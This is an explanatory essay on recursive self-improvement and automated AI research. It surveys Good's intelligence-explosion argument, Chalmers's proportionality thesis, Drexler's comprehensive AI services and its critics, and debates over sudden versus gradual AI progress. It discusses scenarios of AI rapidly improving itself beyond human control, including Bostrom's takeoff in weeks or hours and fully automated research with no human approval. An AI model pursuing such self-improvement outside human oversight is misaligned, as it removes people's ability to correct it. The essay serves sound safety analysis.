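# Recursive Self-Improvement and What Automated AI Research Would Require

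## What recursive self-improvement means and how AI models are built

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain makes the next easier to produce. In its full form, the process needs no human work. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in the early 1960s, and for decades writers used it mostly as a premise in forecasts about machines far more capable than people. Companies are now trying to put it into practice. The largest AI developers use their own models to write research code and run experiments for the next generation of models, and some expect to hand over much more of the work.

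A forecast of recursive self-improvement can assume a machine that improves itself, or it can explain how the improvement happens. An explanation has to cover who or what picks the problem, writes the code, runs the experiment, finds the chips to run it on, and decides whether the result counts as an improvement. This choice matters most for predictions about speed. A forecaster who assumes a single ability to self-improve can choose any growth rate, but a process with many parts may be limited by its slowest part.

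### Good's argument and the seed AI

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument built on this definition takes only a few lines, and comes apart into premises and conclusions:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every person at every intellectual activity (by definition).
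2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each of those machines could do the same in its turn (Good leaves this step unstated).
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

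Good attached a condition to the last point: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's paper describes people building the first ultraintelligent machine through ordinary research, with experiments and wrong turns, but it describes no such process for the machines that follow. The first machine would probably contain a large artificial neural network that learns from positive and negative reinforcement, and its designers would find the right settings by "successive approximation, using speculation, theory, and experiment". Good declined to predict how ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, writing "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

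In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later recast the argument as a chain and identified the assumption it depends on. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, and let δ be the margin by which it exceeds its creator, AI₀. If every system AIₙ creates a successor AIₙ₊₁ that exceeds it by at least δ, then enough steps lead to a system far beyond human level. This requires that a gain in intelligence always bring a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. He gave three ways it might fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit. More intelligent systems may not be better designers. Or returns may diminish, so that a 10% gain yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. With those numbers, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above the starting point,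 even though every system improves on the one before.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with that capacity. Whether other abilities also increase depends on how strongly they correlate with that capacity, and he treated this as an open question for each ability.

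Between Good and Chalmers, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the self-improving machine in more detail and named it "seed AI". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined this as an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and so to improve recursively. He contrasted it with human culture, which he called weakly self-improving because each piece of knowledge makes the next easier to acquire but the brains acquiring it stay the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains feed back into whatever does the improving. Yudkowsky expected programmers to dominate the early stages, with the AI confined to small parts of itself and to simple measures of success that the programmers supply. "Open-ended self-improvement" would begin only when each round of changes made the AI capable enough to find the next round without the programmers' help.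 In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gave a much shorter account, in which an advanced and easily modifiable machine "applies its wits" to create a smarter version of itself, which does the same, each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. He allowed that the transition might instead be gradual and involve many systems. The picture of a single general agent that rewrites itself until it is far more capable than people is the classic AGI (artificial general intelligence) model.

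### Three senses of "primitive"

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler objected that self-improvement conceals a whole process of research and development. He was in effect complaining that other writers had used it as a primitive, an element of a model that is taken as given and not explained in terms of simpler parts. The complaint can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse. The division below is meant to help explain them and does not come from any of the writers discussed here.

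In its mildest sense, a primitive is a simplification in a model. Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity is an example. He does not explain what programming ability consists of, and he does not need to, since he wants to know under what conditions growth would continue. Whether the omission does harm depends on what the model is used for. A single quantity may be enough to show that acceleration is possible, but it is a poor guide to whether acceleration will come within five years. The supply of chips or the time that experiments take could determine that, and the model includes neither.

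A stronger claim is that the machine itself contains one simple mechanism, perhaps a single algorithm, whose operation is self-improvement. The classic texts support this less than a critic might expect. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for "a single essence of intelligence" and described intelligence as a system of many interdependent subsystems. In his account, recursive self-improvement comes late, after an AI has considerable general intelligence and understands its own design. Yudkowsky has since lost confidence in the chapter's theory of intelligence, but the chapter shows that the idea of seed AI did not depend on a simple mechanism. Bostrom's description of a machine that applies its wits is compatible with a simple mechanism, though he does not claim there is one.

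"Primitive" can also have a historical sense, in which self-improvement is a single event with a date. Good's first ultraintelligent machine and Bostrom's scenario of weeks or hours both suggest such a date. In journalism, Scribner's *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (2026) similarly describes developers as approaching an "RSI threshold", using the common abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. The November 2026 *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead describes a gradual process in which people delegate more and more research work to AI systems, which might or might not end in full automation.

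These claims are independent. One growth rate might summarise a research process with thousands of parts well enough for some purposes. A simple mechanism might work slowly, over decades. And a process that people automate piece by piece could still change suddenly if software took over the one task holding up all the others. An argument that self-improvement has many parts therefore counts against the simple mechanism, but it does not by itself show that a simplified model gives wrong answers or that the change will be gradual.

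### How a frontier model is made

The parts depend on how developers currently build AI systems. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers write a training program that sets the weights. *From Scale to Skill* (TheSequence, 2025) divides this training into two phases.

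In pretraining, the program gives the network text from an enormous collection, compares the network's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, the network acquires broad knowledge of language, facts and code. It is then good at continuing a document but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

Post-training refines the model after pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples of tasks with correct responses. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These tasks are set in environments, such as a piece of software with a fault and tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International AI Safety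 Report, reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training.

Developers also have to find out whether a new model is better than the old one. They run it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known ways of scoring, and they test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The evaluator is the test or judge that decides whether a proposed change counts as an improvement. It can be a person, another model, or a program that checks answers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that developers now use language models as judges on a massive scale, for tasks such as filtering training data and grading solutions. Any self-improving process needs an evaluator, and errors in the evaluator directly affect which changes the process selects.

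Large training runs are expensive, so researchers first try most ideas on small models. They train several models of increasing size, with and without the proposed change, and extrapolate from the results. To do this, they can use scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes these laws as highly predictive over a limited range but notes cases where the simple versions fail. A change that helps a small model may therefore do nothing for a large one. Deciding which small results justify a large run takes research judgement, which is the ability to choose worthwhile questions, tell which results to trust, and know when to drop an approach.

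All this takes people, code, data and chips. Toner and colleagues distinguish research scientists, who form hypotheses and interpret results, from research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and build datasets, though the two jobs overlap. Others raise money, hire staff, and obtain and manage the hardware. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* puts the number of researchers at the frontier only in the thousands. Outsiders know only part of the process because the large companies mostly stopped publishing their methods around the time of OpenAI's GPT-4. The software vendor Arize points to one exception, a 109-page technical report in which Microsoft described how it trained its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1.

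Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses or that a stock of chips can supply. Software progress means gains from better algorithms, data and training methods, with the amount of hardware held fixed. A common measure is algorithmic efficiency, which triples if a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute. Genewein and colleagues give rough annual rates for three sources of growth in "effective compute". Better hardware multiplies the compute that a dollar buys by about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3, although some estimates are twice as high. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase. Only the factor of 3 is software progress, so an AI system that only invents better training methods affects that factor alone. The other two still depend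 on factories and investors.

A trained language model takes in text and puts out text, or in many cases images. To do research it needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. When the model produces a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model continues from there. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps in this way, using tools and acting on the results. A better scaffold can make a better agent without any change to the model's weights, so "improving the AI" may refer to improving the scaffold or the weights, which matters for programs that rewrite themselves.

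### Repeated improvement, automation and the full loop

A process can improve AI repeatedly without being recursive. An optimising compiler, for instance, is a program that turns a programmer's code into faster machine code. Engineers can run it on each new version of their software and get a speed-up every time. They can also run it on its own code, after which it works faster but finds the same optimisations as before. Yudkowsky placed the optimising compiler at the lowest stage of his scheme, where a program applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more to improve.

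AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the tasks of AI research and development. One participant in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company, was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A person had set up the project, and AI did much of the labour. If the environments work and the next model writes better code, it has improved at a task. If it can also produce more useful environments than its predecessor did, the gain is recursive, because the ability to make the next improvement has also improved.

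Full recursive self-improvement is still hypothetical. A model would find a weakness in its own training, propose a remedy, write the code, test the idea on small models, and judge the results. It would then commit the chips for a large training run, train a successor, and hand the work over to it. The successor would do the same work better, and no person would assign the task or approve the outcome. If a person still has to choose which remedy goes into the large run, the process is not full recursive self-improvement, even if it is very fast and heavily automated.

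Usage outside the technical literature is looser. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press story, some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as recursive self-improvement, while others require full autonomy. AISI also reserves the term for full automation. Under the loosest definition, the process began years ago, when researchers first used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Leading developers treat the full loop as a goal or a prospect and do not claim to have reached it. ABC News reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but cautions that rapid self-improvement is not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue". It also reports that Anthropic's Claude leads part of the company's model research under human supervision.

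## Drexler's argument that self-improvement hides a whole research process

Eric Drexler, known for his work in nanotechnology, approached advanced AI as an engineer would, by asking how somebody would build it. Between 2016 and 2018 he shared a series of documents on the subject with AI safety researchers. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford published them as a report of about 200 pages, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). The argument that self-improvement hides a whole research process takes up one paragraph, in a section that compares the classic AGI model with Drexler's alternative, comprehensive AI services. In that alternative, general capability comes from many AI systems that perform tasks, including building new systems.

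Drexler accepted Good's idea that AI systems could eventually outperform people at AI development and set off an intelligence explosion, and he expected feedback loops to get faster as AI took over more research tasks. But he rejected the assumption that this must happen inside one machine that rewrites itself.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out, with the support that Drexler gives elsewhere in the report, the paragraph makes five claims:

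1. The classic AGI model assumes a system that can improve itself in an open-ended way.
2. Such a system must do whatever fully automated AI research and development would do.
3. Putting that work inside one agent does not reduce the amount or variety of it.
4. So the classic AGI model is no simpler than a model that describes the research process openly. It only looks simpler.
5. Writers who use the classic AGI model usually assume an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning as well. A rival model could assume the same breakthrough, so the assumption gives the classic model no advantage.

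Drexler's argument depends mostly on the claim that self-improvement must do all the work of AI research. In a later section, he says that self-improvement in practice means a system can build systems that are better than itself by some measure, and in particular better at building improved systems. If the system doesn't do every job in this loop, from finding a weakness in the current model to training its successor, either someone outside it does the missing job or the improvement fails. The system must perform the same functions as a human laboratory, but it need not work the same way. It might run ten thousand experiments where people would run ten, but it still needs some way to tell a good change from a bad one.

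Drexler writes that "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents", which is close to a truism. Putting the work of research inside one agent does not make that work simpler, just as reporting a company's output as one figure does not make the company easier to run.

If somebody discovered a learning method powerful enough to let an agent redesign itself, a team building specialised tools for AI research could use the same method. The discovery would speed up both projects, so it gives no reason to expect the agent rather than the tools. Whether AI advances through discoveries of that size is a separate, empirical question.

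So far, Drexler has argued only that the classic AGI model is no simpler than its rival. In the surrounding section, he also claims that it is more complex, because its capabilities must be fitted together inside a single autonomous, self-modifying agent, which takes extra work. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, questioned this in the comments on *Reframing Superintelligence* (Shah, 2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Dai wrote that most of the section supports only the weaker claim, that a general agent isn't simpler than a set of services, and asked why integration should add much complexity. Dai suggested that somebody could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connect both to the internet so that they can call on other services.

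Shah replied that Drexler would probably not call this an AGI agent, because no training process had directed the whole assembly toward one long-term goal. This defends the bolder claim mainly by narrowing the definition of an agent. Dai's assembly is also much like the agents that companies now sell, in which a scaffold connects a language model to tools. The bolder claim is the weaker part of Drexler's case, but the modest claim does not depend on it.

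### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler's alternative starts from how people already develop AI. In Shah's summary, a service is an AI system that does a particular task within fixed limits on output, resources and time. A translation program is a service, even if translating well requires deep knowledge of history and engineering. So is a program that searches for a better network design and stops after a fixed amount of computing. The company employee who generated a thousand training environments with internal AI tools was using services in this sense.

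Drexler argues that if advances in AI let people automate and speed up every human task, a little at a time, they will also let people automate and speed up the parts of AI research that people still do by hand, since those are human tasks too. The premise is a strong assumption, and anyone who doubts that AI can acquire research judgement will reject it. Supporters of the classic AGI model can't easily reject it, because Good's ultraintelligent machine is supposed to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

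Drexler's evidence that the process had begun came mostly from 2017. Researchers had built programs that searched for good training settings, network architectures, and rules for adjusting a network's weights during training. People still had to define the range of options for each search. Drexler expected them to keep doing this for some time, and to keep supplying the fundamental innovations. He thought partial automation would matter anyway, because a lot of progress comes from trying slightly new components in new combinations, and a program that does this quickly gets more out of each human insight.

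Drexler describes a research pipeline that runs from the general to the specific. Basic research finds principles and mechanisms and turns them into reusable parts, such as algorithms, network components and training methods. A developer who needs a system for a particular task selects and combines these parts, trains the result on data for the task, measures its performance and revises the design. AI tools can take over any of these steps without changing the overall structure. People can stay involved at any point, though Drexler expected their work to shift from technical implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating performance.

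AI development produces the tools it uses, including a system that helps build other AI systems and one that runs exploratory research. When either system adds better components to the shared stock, developers can use them to build better versions of both. The improvement is recursive, but no system has altered itself. Drexler wrote that his model contains "no locus of activity that corresponds to recursive 'self' improvement". The technology improves as a whole, much as it does in today's research community, where no single laboratory or program contains the entire process.

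The blogger Peter McCluskey, in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), compared this with an earlier change in Drexler's thinking. Drexler first described nanotechnology as machines that copy themselves. Worries that such machines might multiply out of control led him to recommend factories instead. No machine in these factories could copy itself, but people could use the products to build better factories. McCluskey observed that in both cases Drexler kept the recursion but dropped the idea of a machine copying or improving itself.

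Drexler also separates the systems that do the development from the systems they produce. A translation program doesn't need to include the system that built it. Developers can use far more computing to build a system than it will use on any one job, and they can test a fixed version before releasing it. The case is stronger when many copies are in use. If 1,000 self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the fleet gathers a given amount of experience in a thousandth of the time one car would need, and the cost of training is spread across all of them, so a car that learned only from its own driving could not compete. Drexler concludes that self-modification is a poor default model of how AI systems improve, though he allows that the term may be natural when new code automatically replaces old code inside one system.

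The word "comprehensive" in Drexler's model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), refers to tasks for which no service exists yet. A request for such a task goes to a service that builds other services, either by adapting an existing model or by training a new one. The first result takes longer and needs more resources, because training requires data and computing. Later requests of the same kind need far fewer. If the service-builder can't handle the request, it goes to broader research systems, which search over architectures, training algorithms and datasets. The collection as a whole could then take on any task, and Drexler treated the "C" in CAIS as equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

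Drexler presented near-complete automation of AI research as the natural consequence of taking advanced AI seriously, and as the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. Readers have sometimes missed how far he meant the automation to go. In a *Book Review* (2019) of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that superintelligent services would not self-improve, which is right in that no individual service needs to improve itself. But he also wrote that human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights and build something new, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project that was nobody's first choice.

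### Ordinary research would benefit first

Drexler also argued that developers would use AI to speed up ordinary research before they built a self-contained, self-improving agent. A self-improving AI must, by definition, be able to build AI systems, and in the classic stories of an AI takeover it has this skill before it becomes superhuman at everything else. It will also have had weaker predecessors, with smaller datasets, less training or worse designs. Developers will know how to train and run these predecessors, and will have plenty of uses for programs that speed up AI development, so they will put them to work on ordinary research. They may later decide to package such abilities in a sealed, self-improving agent, but by then they will already have much of the benefit.

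This depends on useful predecessors existing long enough for people to use them. If one discovery took a system from useless at AI research to better than any human team within days, ordinary research would gain very little before the self-improving system arrived. There is also less of a contrast if developers hand a single predecessor the whole research job at once, because speeding up ordinary research and building a self-improving system would then be much the same decision. Events so far have followed Drexler's order, since developers already use their models for ordinary research and the full loop remains a goal.

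### What this does to "primitive"

A modeller who treats self-improvement as a single quantity can accept nearly everything in Drexler's paragraph. The links in Chalmers's chain of ever more capable AI systems could be successive states of a whole research organisation, including its services, staff and chips. The proportionality thesis would then concern the organisation's capacity to improve its own tools, and the mathematics would be the same. But if Drexler is right, a self-improving agent needs the same dozens of assumptions as a research process, so the modeller can no longer favour the single agent on the grounds that it seems to need only one.

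The argument is stronger against the idea of a single simple mechanism inside the machine. AI research is complicated, so no mechanism can do it by doing something simple. But Drexler's paragraph does not rule out a mechanism with a simple design that learns to do complicated work.

This point has almost no bearing on whether self-improvement will be a single event at a particular time. Drexler bases his case for gradual change on the argument about predecessors. In the same report, he warned that extreme risks might be relatively avoidable but arise more quickly than people expected.

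### Drexler's own black boxes

One defence of the classic AGI model is that every model leaves something unexplained, including Drexler's. He recommends describing components as software engineers do, by what they do and not how they do it, and he defines services this way. Many services would be neural networks whose internal workings nobody understands. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo complained that Drexler's model replaces a fuzzy notion of AGI with a fuzzy notion of a service, one that makes sense for current technology but perhaps not for much more powerful systems.

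Drexler has in effect replaced one large black box with many small ones. This is useful because researchers can test today how well AI writes training code or how often it picks a worthwhile experiment, while self-improvement as a whole is much harder to test before it happens. But since his account still contains black boxes, the defence succeeds against anyone who thinks it illegitimate to take self-improvement as given. Drexler did not go that far, since he said that a simplified services model could make equally arbitrary assumptions. The defence does not affect his claim that the classic model gains no simplicity.

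### Simple rules and complex abilities

A deeper objection is that equal work doesn't imply equal complexity, since two systems can do the same job even if one has a far simpler design. Pretraining, for example, applies one short rule for reducing errors in next-token prediction, and the network learns grammar, facts and programming without anyone writing a module for each. A critic can therefore accept that a self-improving system must do everything AI research does, but still argue that its designers need to specify very little.

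In the comments on his summary, Shah wrote that Drexler's forecast could fail if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm", because a general agent might then arrive before comprehensive services. He thought services were more likely than any other single scenario, because they continue existing trends, but probably not more likely than all the alternatives combined. Another commenter replied that such an algorithm would not have to produce an agent, since developers could use it inside each service in place of earlier methods. This reply applies Drexler's point about breakthroughs to the discovery of a single, simple algorithm.

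Drexler himself describes "learning kernels", compact systems that, given computing resources, auxiliary components and a set of sample tasks, expand into a range of systems that perform those tasks. His examples of tasks include translation, robot control, spacecraft design and theorem proving. He proposes a competition to make kernels as compact as possible, measured mainly by the number of bits in the shortest description sufficient to build the system. He says AI researchers already work in roughly this way, since an architecture and a training algorithm are much more compact than the trained system. So he cannot have believed that broad competence needs a long specification.

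But a kernel is only part of the process. Something has to develop it, and it needs data, tasks, computing power and tests from outside. A short learning rule doesn't reduce the work needed to turn an idea into a better model. The rule for pretraining takes a few lines to state, yet frontier research still occupies thousands of people. The classic AGI model may be simple in the sense of having a short design, as the objection claims, but Drexler's argument still holds if "simplicity" means having less work to do. Forecasts of speed depend mostly on the amount of work.

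### Whether one integrated system would do better

Most of the 2019 responses were about whether a collection of services could compete with one integrated system. Shah doubted that it could, citing the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of building separate parts and joining them. This approach had prevailed in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be prevailing in robotics. He expected services to come first, because structured approaches need less computing, and integrated systems to gradually replace them once developers had enough compute, data and model capacity.

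Ngo argued that integration might win because many complex tasks do not split cleanly. For example, while writing his response, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and essays and kept revising. He could not see how a service for understanding ideas would pass this impression to a service for writing essays. He objected only to modules whose roles and connections people must specify, or even understand, because he expected learned arrangements to outperform them. If any useful piece of computation counts as a service, so does each lobe of the brain, and there is no longer a contrast between services and a unified agent.

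Alexander raised a related doubt about tasks with few precedents, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. AI research has such tasks too. Deciding which small experiment justifies a large training run may draw on nearly everything a researcher knows, so a narrow service might do it badly.

Drexler had replied to some of this in the report. He argued that end-to-end training works well within a task, but that it is hard to see what single objective would efficiently teach one system to drive, hold a conversation and do AI research. Separate training can also make each part more robust. A system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would benefit from a model of human behaviour trained more widely. In an email that Shah quoted, Drexler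 blamed the "illusion of simplicity" for the intuition that unified agents must be more flexible or efficient.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), compared the dispute to an older one over the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant companies, but most scholars no longer do. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with its core decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. By analogy, AI tasks will come in lumps of different sizes, with large lumps where splitting the work would be very wasteful. Hanson thought the critics underestimated how hard it is to build large unstructured software, and that AI systems of much greater scope would need more internal structure than current ones.

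A large firm is integrated but still has departments, so the analogy shows that integration and structure are compatible. It does not settle how large the lumps are in AI research. McCluskey suggested testing Drexler's view of modularity on self-driving cars, which should contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was broadly right and fewer if he was wrong. McCluskey looked for the answer but did not find a clear one.

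These objections bear on Drexler's prediction that developers would build separate services and keep them separate. They mostly don't affect his argument about hidden complexity, because an integrated system would still have to run experiments and judge the results. Ngo observed, however, that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, merging them would be efficient. An advance in one shared faculty could then automate many research tasks together, and the piecemeal progress Drexler described might come in large steps.

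### What language models changed

One comment on Shah's summary described an arrangement halfway between separate services and a single system. Text classifiers, a keyboard's auto-correction and a translation program would use one language-modelling service, which would learn from their errors. Within a few years the industry had gone further and was adapting single large models to these and many other uses.

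Drexler had not foreseen this, and in 2023 he reviewed his report in light of it. He thought the abstract picture of AI development still fitted well. The most striking uses of AI in AI development were language models that generated training data for language models, and models that supplied feedback for training. Neither involved a system modifying itself. He also noted that strongly recursive progress in basic research had not yet happened.

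Drexler's revisions concerned the products of AI research. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but now a single technology could translate, summarise, converse and write code. Developers specialised a general model through further training and instructions. He conceded that language models weaken the argument about complexity significantly, though not decisively, because they show how one system can have broad abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought. He expected people to build them, although he still saw little extra value in doing so.

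The forum post *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) likewise treated the absence of such general-purpose models as a gap in the report that left its core intact. A commenter disagreed because GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, seemed much closer to a unified system than Drexler's readers would have expected. The commenter said that its copies were identical, shared the same memories and received the same upgrades, and that the field had settled around three big laboratories with three big models. The post's author accepted that GPT-4 was not modular and that this counted against Drexler, but argued that it was still a bounded service whose copies did not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. The author expected self-improvement to take the form of AI systems assisting researchers, with people gradually becoming unnecessary, and thought this more likely than a single network modifying parts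 of itself during training.

Both sides of that exchange were describing the finished model, not the separate process that made GPT-4. That process took an organisation with staff, software, data and chips, as one would expect from Drexler's argument about hidden work. General models do change how the process can be automated. The same model can write code for one experiment and grade the results of another, so a better model may improve many parts of the research at once, whereas Drexler in 2019 pictured a separate tool for each. All the jobs still need to be done, and people have to do the ones the model cannot.

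## Whether AI progress comes from single breakthroughs or many small steps

Drexler complained that the classic AGI model usually relies on an unexplained breakthrough in machine learning. Some writers do give reasons for expecting one, and whether they are right affects how much of the research process AI would have to automate. If a single discovery could produce most of the gain, capability might rise sharply while people still did most AI research themselves. If progress comes mainly from thousands of small improvements, people or AI systems have to find, test and combine them, and AI development can go no faster than that work.

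### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI gains when it uses its improvements to improve itself further. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The Chicago reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. If all the neutrons had been immediate, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

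The delay therefore matters as much as the size of the return. Better code helps an AI almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to help. Yudkowsky's scenario of very fast growth needs a k well above 1 from quick improvements, which the AI can make in its own software or on hardware it can rent.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns are this high comes from human evolution. Natural selection works through random mutation and recombination, without foresight, and its basic method stayed the same while human ancestors evolved. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the one before, later steps should have taken far longer. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He inferred that intelligence had grown roughly in line with the total amount of selection, or somewhat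 faster.

He then imagined the same curve driven by a self-improving mind instead of selection. Selection applies steady pressure from outside, whereas the mind would supply its own pressure, which would grow as it improved. Such a mind would either stall, because its changes are too small to matter, or break through and accelerate. Only a narrow range of minds in between would make slow, steady progress without outside help.

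Yudkowsky called his comparison of the evolutionary intervals "incredibly oversimplified" and listed several complications. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. People can only observe a planet where intelligence evolved, so its history may make intelligence look easier to produce than it is. And part of the human advantage over chimpanzees may be a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge across generations. This last complication has become more important since 2013, because language models learn from humanity's accumulated writing and so have already had much of that gain.

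The argument covers returns in detail but includes little about the discovery that would start the process. Yudkowsky offered three possible triggers. Researchers might make a basic breakthrough that lets an AI understand and redesign more of its own algorithms. A population of self-modifying programs, with a test to select the fittest, might happen upon a series of improvements that does not level off. Or somebody might apply an unprecedented amount of computing power to algorithms that scale tolerably well. Only the first is a breakthrough in the usual sense, and the last is close to what AI companies later did. Evolution built the human brain through many small genetic changes. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect an AI to improve through a long series of small, very rapid steps.

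### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues more directly for a single discovery. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump to superintelligence.) He expects researchers to find a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack. He thinks today's developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

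His evidence that such a core exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Byrnes describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and repeats a similar structure about 100 million times. The design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet people used this one design, without modification, to invent farming, science and computers. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and none of the dozens of conflicting theories has produced a simulation of practical use. Byrnes concludes that AI researchers have yet to find at least one very powerful learning algorithm.

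Byrnes thinks training an AI of this kind to human level might take a couple of weeks on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. Once the method first looks relevant to general intelligence, he expects it to take zero to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes continued progress with language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes expects this period to last at most two years, and he does not rule out that a single training run could cover all of it.

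The difference comes from how the two kinds of system learn. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but, Byrnes argues, ties it to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, most of the difficult development would be done. He compares it to AlphaZero, the game-playing program that learned without human games. Once such a program reaches the level of a skilled human, which takes a lot of work, getting it far above human level takes very little more.

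Recursive self-improvement has only a minor role in Byrnes's account. He thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI that does AI research, because an AI good enough at research to speed up progress would already have the general competence that matters. Self-improvement would shorten a period that was already short. He also expects much of the work of adapting AI to particular jobs to disappear, since a person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without a research project first. This is a real challenge to the idea that capability must come through a large research process, but it applies better to learning an existing job than to advancing a field, because even a very fast learner has to run experiments to find out things that nobody knows.

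Byrnes cannot say what the algorithm is, though it is the most important part of his argument. He also declines to argue in the essay for two of his premises, that language models will never reach superintelligence and that the new method needs so little compute. He offers 5 to 25 years as a rough guess for when such AI will arrive.

One objection is that, with so much money at stake, someone would have found a far better method by now. Byrnes grants that sudden discoveries of this size are rare but argues that an idea can be simple in hindsight and still very hard to find, pointing out that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader noted that several newer architectures match the transformer, the design behind current language models, without clearly beating it, which suggests that they all run into the same limit. Another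 answered that the limit might belong to the general approach these architectures share. A commenter who had worked on models of the brain thought the cortex does roughly what transformers do and that the missing parts lie elsewhere in the brain, in which case developers might reach general intelligence by adding components to a language model. Another commenter suggested combining the new method with imitation learning or language models, which would make it useful sooner and its rise more gradual.

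Language models might also find the new method themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as earlier research tools like the programming library PyTorch did. That comparison looks weaker now that AI systems have proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, a result Genewein and colleagues cite. Proving this is different from inventing a learning algorithm, but it is well beyond what a programming library does.

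The cortex shows that learning can work differently from current AI training, and the success of language models doesn't rule out a better method. Neither fact implies that a better method would be simple, will be found soon, or would run on a gaming chip.

### Hanson's accumulated parts and Anthropic's account of its own work

Robin Hanson argued the opposing case in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky on whether AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson argued that capability depends on many accumulated parts. In his view, a good architecture helps, but a mind also needs a large stock of knowledge and methods, and a single project can build only a little of that stock on its own.

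Yudkowsky later restated this position, cautioning that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, the world economy is full of intelligent people who invent things and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which corresponds to a k slightly above 1. No single agent contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and human-level AI would not change that overnight. Growth would speed up gradually as AI took over more of the world's mental work.

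Yudkowsky objected that past trends are a good guide only when the new case resembles the old ones. People who extrapolate from past trends also disagree about which trend to use. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of agriculture, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the growth of computing power.

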